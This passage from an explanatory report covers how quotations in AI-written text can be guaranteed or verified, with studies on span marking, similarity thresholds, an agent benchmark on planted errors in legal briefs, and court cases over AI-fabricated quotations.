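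The model also writes the words around each quotation, and these can misrepresent it. For example, the model could introduce sentence S2 from the news report with "The council opposed the design", even though S2 states the opposite. Yeung's blue background at least shows readers which words come from the source. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that their templates can contain errors and recommend checking them separately.

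### The cost in fluency

Inserted sentences often don't fit the text around them. In one of the hospital answers, the template begins, "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and is followed by whole sentences from the notes, which all begin differently. One describes how the wound was healing after the operation, which can't be a reason the operation was performed.

The hospital task also limited answers to 75 words. When the inserted sentences took an answer over the limit, Kovács and colleagues had a model condense it. One condensed answer left out the words "was immediately taken to the operating room" from a sentence in the patient's notes, but kept the sentence's number beside the rest. A reader could wrongly take that number as a sign of exact wording. Software can keep the guarantee by dropping whole sentences or asking the model to choose fewer, but not by letting the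 model edit them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a whole cited sentence may also contain a lot of irrelevant text and still lack something the reader needs. S3 in the news report, "They will vote again in May", is complete and exact, but it doesn't identify who "they" are. Chen and colleagues propose training models to cite short but sufficient parts of sentences.

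### Quoting part of a sentence

A writer would probably quote only two words of S2, reporting that members thought the plan "too costly". To do this by reference, the model needs a way to mark where the fragment starts and ends.

Character positions are the obvious choice and a poor one. In S2, "too costly" runs from position 24 to position 34. If the model is two characters out, the software inserts "t too cost", which is verbatim and useless. Models make such mistakes often, because they read tokens and have no direct view of character positions. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared several ways for a model to mark part of a text. These are the scores of Llama 3.3 70B on two tasks, where 100 is perfect:

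| How the model marks the words | Finding names | Finding one of several identical phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gives character positions | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Gives character positions, with the numbers printed in the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Writes out the words for software to find | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Writes out the words and which occurrence it means | 81.6 | 86.5 |
| Copies the whole text with tags around the words | 82.8 | 79.5 |

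Printing the numbers in the text helps a lot, because the model can copy a number instead of counting. But Semin and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers make the text harder for the model to understand. They tested names and short phrases, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well this would work for quotations.

Writing out the words worked well for names, but it still relies on the model to copy accurately. In one example, the text had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and Llama wrote "Saint-Gaudens", which software couldn't match. This failure is fairly safe for quotation, because the software finds no match and can refuse to insert anything. A model could also write only the first and last few words of a long passage and let the software supply everything in between. If those words occur more than once, the model would have to specify which occurrence to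 use.

Numbering the words would probably suit quotation best. The model could write "Members thought the plan", followed by a reference to words 5 and 6 of S2, and the software would insert "too costly". The result would read naturally and the quoted words would be exact. The software could also join two fragments of the same sentence with an ellipsis, so the model could never leave out words between them without marking the gap. However, the software couldn't stop the model from choosing misleading fragments, such as "Most members … praised its design."

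## Can checking catch a wrong quotation afterwards?

Ordinary software can catch every changed word in a finished quotation if it has the right source text and requires an exact match. It can't check whether the quotation is fair to its context. The check needs only the finished text and the source, so it works on quotations from any model or human writer.

### From quotation marks to a verdict

A full check has six steps:

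1. Software extracts each passage in quotation marks, along with the source that the text gives for it.
2. It fetches that source, ideally in the version the writer used.
3. It normalises both texts, so that apostrophes, dashes and spaces have the same form and words split by a line break are whole again.
4. It searches the source for the quotation. If it finds an exact match, the wording passes.
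5. If it finds none, it looks for the passage that differs least from the quotation and marks the differences.
6. A person or program then corrects the quotation, removes the quotation marks or rejects the quotation altogether.

If the software strips out all punctuation in the third step, "1.5 percent" becomes "15 percent", and a false figure then matches the source.

In the fourth step, the software should search only the cited source. A web search for one of Ars Technica's false quotations would probably find exact matches in news stories about the mistake. Legal databases have a similar problem, because a judge who reprints a false quotation to condemn it puts it into the record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how these databases represent invented authorities.

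Daniel Griffin wrote a simple checker of this kind in October 2023 to test quotations that Claude had taken from PDFs. It finds the best match for each quotation, scores the match and colours the differences. In his example, Claude had silently changed the PDF's misspelling "fine-turning" to "fine-tuning". A strict check flags this, and an editor can decide whether to restore the error or mark the correction.

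The last step, correction, is safe when software copies the words from the source, as in quotation by reference, because a model that rewrites the quotation could misquote it again. A wrong quotation can be corrected only if it is based on a real passage, and about two-thirds of those in the 2025 scripture competition were not.

Checking a quotation is different from checking that its source exists. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free lookup that shows whether a legal citation leads to a real case. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup doesn't show whether the case supports the point it is cited for, and that finding out takes "a careful read". Even an exact quotation can fail to support the claim beside it, as often happened when Claude Opus 5 quoted medical guidelines.

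### Why a 90 percent match isn't enough

Many programs for comparing text give a similarity score, and it's tempting to pass every quotation above some threshold. Suppose a source has this invented sentence of 20 words:

"The committee found that the drug, which it tested in two trials, may reduce the risk of stroke in adults."

The table shows what happens if the software passes any quotation that matches at least 90 percent of those words.

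| Quotation | Words that match | Result | Is the quotation accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" becomes "will" | 19 of 20 (95%) | Pass | No, and the claim changes |
| "reduce" becomes "lower" | 19 of 20 (95%) | Pass | No, though the meaning survives |
| An ellipsis replaces "which it tested in two trials" | 14 of 20 (70%) | Fail | Yes, with a marked omission |
| The wording is exact, but the stored source has three scanning errors | 17 of 20 (85%) | Fail | Yes |

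The threshold gets all four wrong by the verbatim standard. Counting characters doesn't help, because changing "may" to "will" takes only four edits, so a sentence of more than 100 characters would still score about 96 percent.

A fixed threshold also gets more lenient as quotations get longer. At 90 percent, one wrong word is enough to fail a quotation of nine words, but a quotation of 50 words can have five wrong words and pass. To reject any single changed word in a quotation of n words, the threshold must satisfy

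threshold > (n − 1) / n

That means more than 95 percent for 20 words and more than 99 percent for 100 words. At that point, the software might as well require an exact match.

A developer could require that all numbers and certain words, such as "not", "may" and "will", always match. This would catch the worst changes, but no list covers every word that matters. The similarity score is better for finding the nearest passage than for deciding whether the quotation is right.

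### When a correct quotation fails

Exact matching has the opposite weakness. It rejects some good quotations, for reasons that a developer can partly anticipate:

- **Ellipses.** Checking the pieces between the ellipses separately, and in order, clears honest omissions, and also dishonest ones.
- **Brackets.** A writer may print "[W]here" for "where" to start a sentence, or replace "she" with a name. The software can skip whatever is in brackets, but a person then has to check it, since a writer could also insert "[not]".
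- **Scanning errors.** Apart from misread letters, hyphens at line ends and quotations that run across columns or pages cause trouble, as Griffin notes. An editor can compare the quotation with an image of the page.
- **Revised web pages.** The quotation may have been exact on the day the writer copied it. Unless someone saved a dated copy, the software can't distinguish a misquotation from a later edit.

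Each allowance reduces false alarms but leaves more for a person to judge. It therefore makes sense to try the strict match first and report which allowances a quotation needed to pass.

### A test on court briefs

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study from June 2026, tested whether AI agents could find planted errors in legal writing. The errors were of five types:

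- a citation to a case that doesn't exist
- a case name that doesn't belong with its citation
- a wrong page number
- an altered quotation
- a claim that the cited case doesn't support

A database lookup can reveal the first two, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, while detecting the others requires the text of the court's opinion.

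Most of the test material came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers created the altered quotations by having a model replace one or two words with synonyms. For example, "specifically falls within those carve-outs" became "specifically resides within those exclusions". The complete set has 1,107 errors, including 167 altered quotations.

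The agents could search the web and CourtListener, Free Law Project's database of opinions. The second column gives the share of altered quotations that each agent found. The third column covers all five error types, because the agents didn't label their findings by type.

| Agent | Altered quotations found | Findings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 16.9% |
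| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 12.0% |

The samples are small. All the scores except Claude Code's fit a test with 42 altered quotations, of which GPT-5 would have missed two.

String matching should catch these errors easily, since a synonym never matches the original word. The agents had a tool for searching within an opinion, but the weaker ones used it less. It accounted for 37 percent of GPT-5's actions and only 15 percent of Qwen3-8B's. Liu and colleagues found that for 37 percent of the errors GPT-5 missed, it had run out of its 30 permitted steps before it finished checking. So at least some of the misses happened because the agent never compared the quotation with the source, and a program that automatically compares every quotation would avoid them.

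False alarms are the bigger problem for GPT-5, since about six in ten of its findings were wrong. One cause was that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini flagged 66 percent of these as errors, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent.

In ordinary use, errors are rarer than in this test, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged quotations. Suppose a checker catches 95 percent of wrong quotations and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct ones. If 10 out of 1,000 quotations are wrong, it flags nine or ten of those and about 50 correct ones. A person would have to check roughly six flagged quotations to find one error.

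Some of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers. One brief had quoted "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all".

The benchmark covers only a narrow kind of misquotation. The planted synonyms were meant to preserve the meaning, so the scores don't measure how well agents catch a change that alters it, such as "may" to "will". The researchers also didn't plant wholly invented quotations in real cases, though they cite a court filing that contained one.

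### False quotations in court filings

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. It had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and according to Hicks it had more than 2,000 decisions by mid-November, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers.

The database labels false quotations separately in each case, but no total seems to have been published. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analyses 719 entries and lists false quotations among the frequent types, behind fabricated citations, but doesn't give a number. Anyone could download the data and count the labels.

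Such a count would still miss many false quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The entry for the case records ten instances of fabricated case law but only one of false quotation, so the "false quotation" label seems to leave out most quotations from cases that don't exist. The label may also cover several kinds of error. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a smaller analysis of the same data, counts wrongly attributed quotations as false quotes, along with inaccurate and nonexistent ones.

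A lawyer can get into trouble for a false quotation even without citing an invented case. A false quotation is the only error Charlotin records for *LaRoche v. Sterett*, which Vermont's Supreme Court decided in November 2025. The court required the lawyer to file its order in all of the lawyer's pending cases in the state's Superior Court.

A Delaware case shows how a correction can fail. A lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and didn't verify the result. When the other side pointed out fabricated quotations, he filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the false statements of law. One sentence still cited a decision for a principle about fiduciaries' financial interests that the decision doesn't contain. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake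 Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

Removing the quotation marks from a misquotation fixes it only if the remaining sentence is a fair paraphrase, so whoever removes them has to read the source. Some courts want to make that responsibility explicit. Texas has proposed that people who sign filings vouch for the quotations in them as well as the citations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

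### Exact words that mislead

The words "it is safe" are an exact extract from "I do not think it is safe". They pass the strictest test of wording, with no ellipsis to warn the reader, and they reverse what the speaker said. The same three words can mislead in other ways:

| Source | What the extract leaves out | Would quoting the full sentence help? |
|---|---|---|
| I do not think it is safe. | The denial | Yes |
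| If the valve holds, it is safe. | The condition | Yes |
| The manufacturer says it is safe. | The real speaker | Yes |
| We believed it is safe. We were wrong. | The retraction | No |

Software could flag the first three by extending each quotation to the full sentence and looking for words such as "not", "if" and "says" outside the extract. But it would also flag many fair quotations and miss the retraction in the next sentence, so someone has to read the surrounding passage.

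*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), a Stanford University study, reported that quotation makes checking quicker. The study compared seven ways of answering questions, from lists of source excerpts to answers in a model's own words. In one system between these extremes, GPT-4 built its answers mostly from word-for-word quotations, and software matched each quotation to its source. Paid raters judged answers to 480 questions, including medical ones.

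The raters checked whether each cited source supported at least one claim in its sentence, a measure called citation precision. Precision was between 95 and 100 percent for the quoted answers and for the other answers derived from them. Since the quoted words already matched the source, a quoted answer could fail this test mainly by taking them out of context. Worledge and colleagues say that readers of a quotation only have to check its context, while readers of a paraphrase also have to compare its meaning with the source. Rewording the quoted answers made each sentence take over 40 percent longer to verify. Sentences that GPT-4 had written without sources, with citations added afterwards, took up to three times as long.

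The raters found the quoted answers less fluent and less useful than freer ones. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four statements about the films and their directors, without a direct "no". A version that could reword and combine the sources answered the question in its first word. But as answers moved further from quotation, the sources supported fewer of their sentences. For Google's Gemini, in the version from August and September 2024, only 15 percent of sentences were fully supported.

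The best choice therefore depends on the reader's purpose. For medical or legal questions, a clumsy answer that someone can check quickly may be more useful than a smooth one.

### Software, a second model or a person?

String matching, a second model and a human reader catch different errors:

| Error | String matching | Second model | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed word | Always, with the right text and an exact match | 31 to 95 percent in the test on briefs | Yes, with a word-by-word comparison |
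| Invented quotation | Always, if it has the complete source | Likely, if it searches the source | Yes, after searching the source |
| Wrong speaker | No | Possibly | Yes, if the source makes it clear |
| Words out of context | No | Possibly | Yes, after reading the passage around them |
| Error in the stored source | No | Sometimes, if the error is obvious | Yes, with the original page or recording |

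Editors should leave the comparison of a quotation with its source to software, because string matching does it better. Sachs found that people notice a change of meaning much more readily than a change of wording, so someone who reads the source and then the quotation may accept a synonym.

A second model can suggest who the speaker is or point out a missing condition, but none of the studies here measured how reliably models detect quotations out of context. The model shouldn't overrule the string match, since it may accept a close paraphrase. Software could first compare every quotation with its source. A person would then read the passage around each one that passed, perhaps with a model's comments, and deal with those that failed.

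### When the checker can't get the source

If the checker can't open the source, the right verdict is "not checked". Gemini often made the mistake of treating a missing source as proof that a legal citation was fabricated.

Paywalls are a common reason that a checker can't find a real source. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from real briefs, and CourtListener couldn't find about 10 percent of them. Most of those used the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, two commercial databases. Commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, which many people who represent themselves in court can't afford.

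An agent can look for another document that quotes the same passage. In one test, GPT-5 confirmed that a missing case existed by finding a court document that cited it. Such a document is reasonable evidence that a case is real but weaker evidence of the case's wording, since it may also contain a misquotation.

The best source for checking spoken words is a recording. Software can search a transcript to find the passage, but a person should then listen to the recording, because the transcriber may have misheard a word or tidied up the grammar. The search should also cover more than the cited source. For example, Steven Rosenbaum cited a book for a remark that Meredith Broussard had actually made on the radio, so a check of that book alone would have suggested that the remark was invented.

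If there is no recording, the writer can ask the speaker. This may reveal that the quotation was invented, but people forget their own wording, and some will accept a sentence they never said because they agree with it. A writer who can confirm the substance but not the words can paraphrase. If the source has disappeared and nobody can confirm the words or the substance, the writer should remove the quotation.
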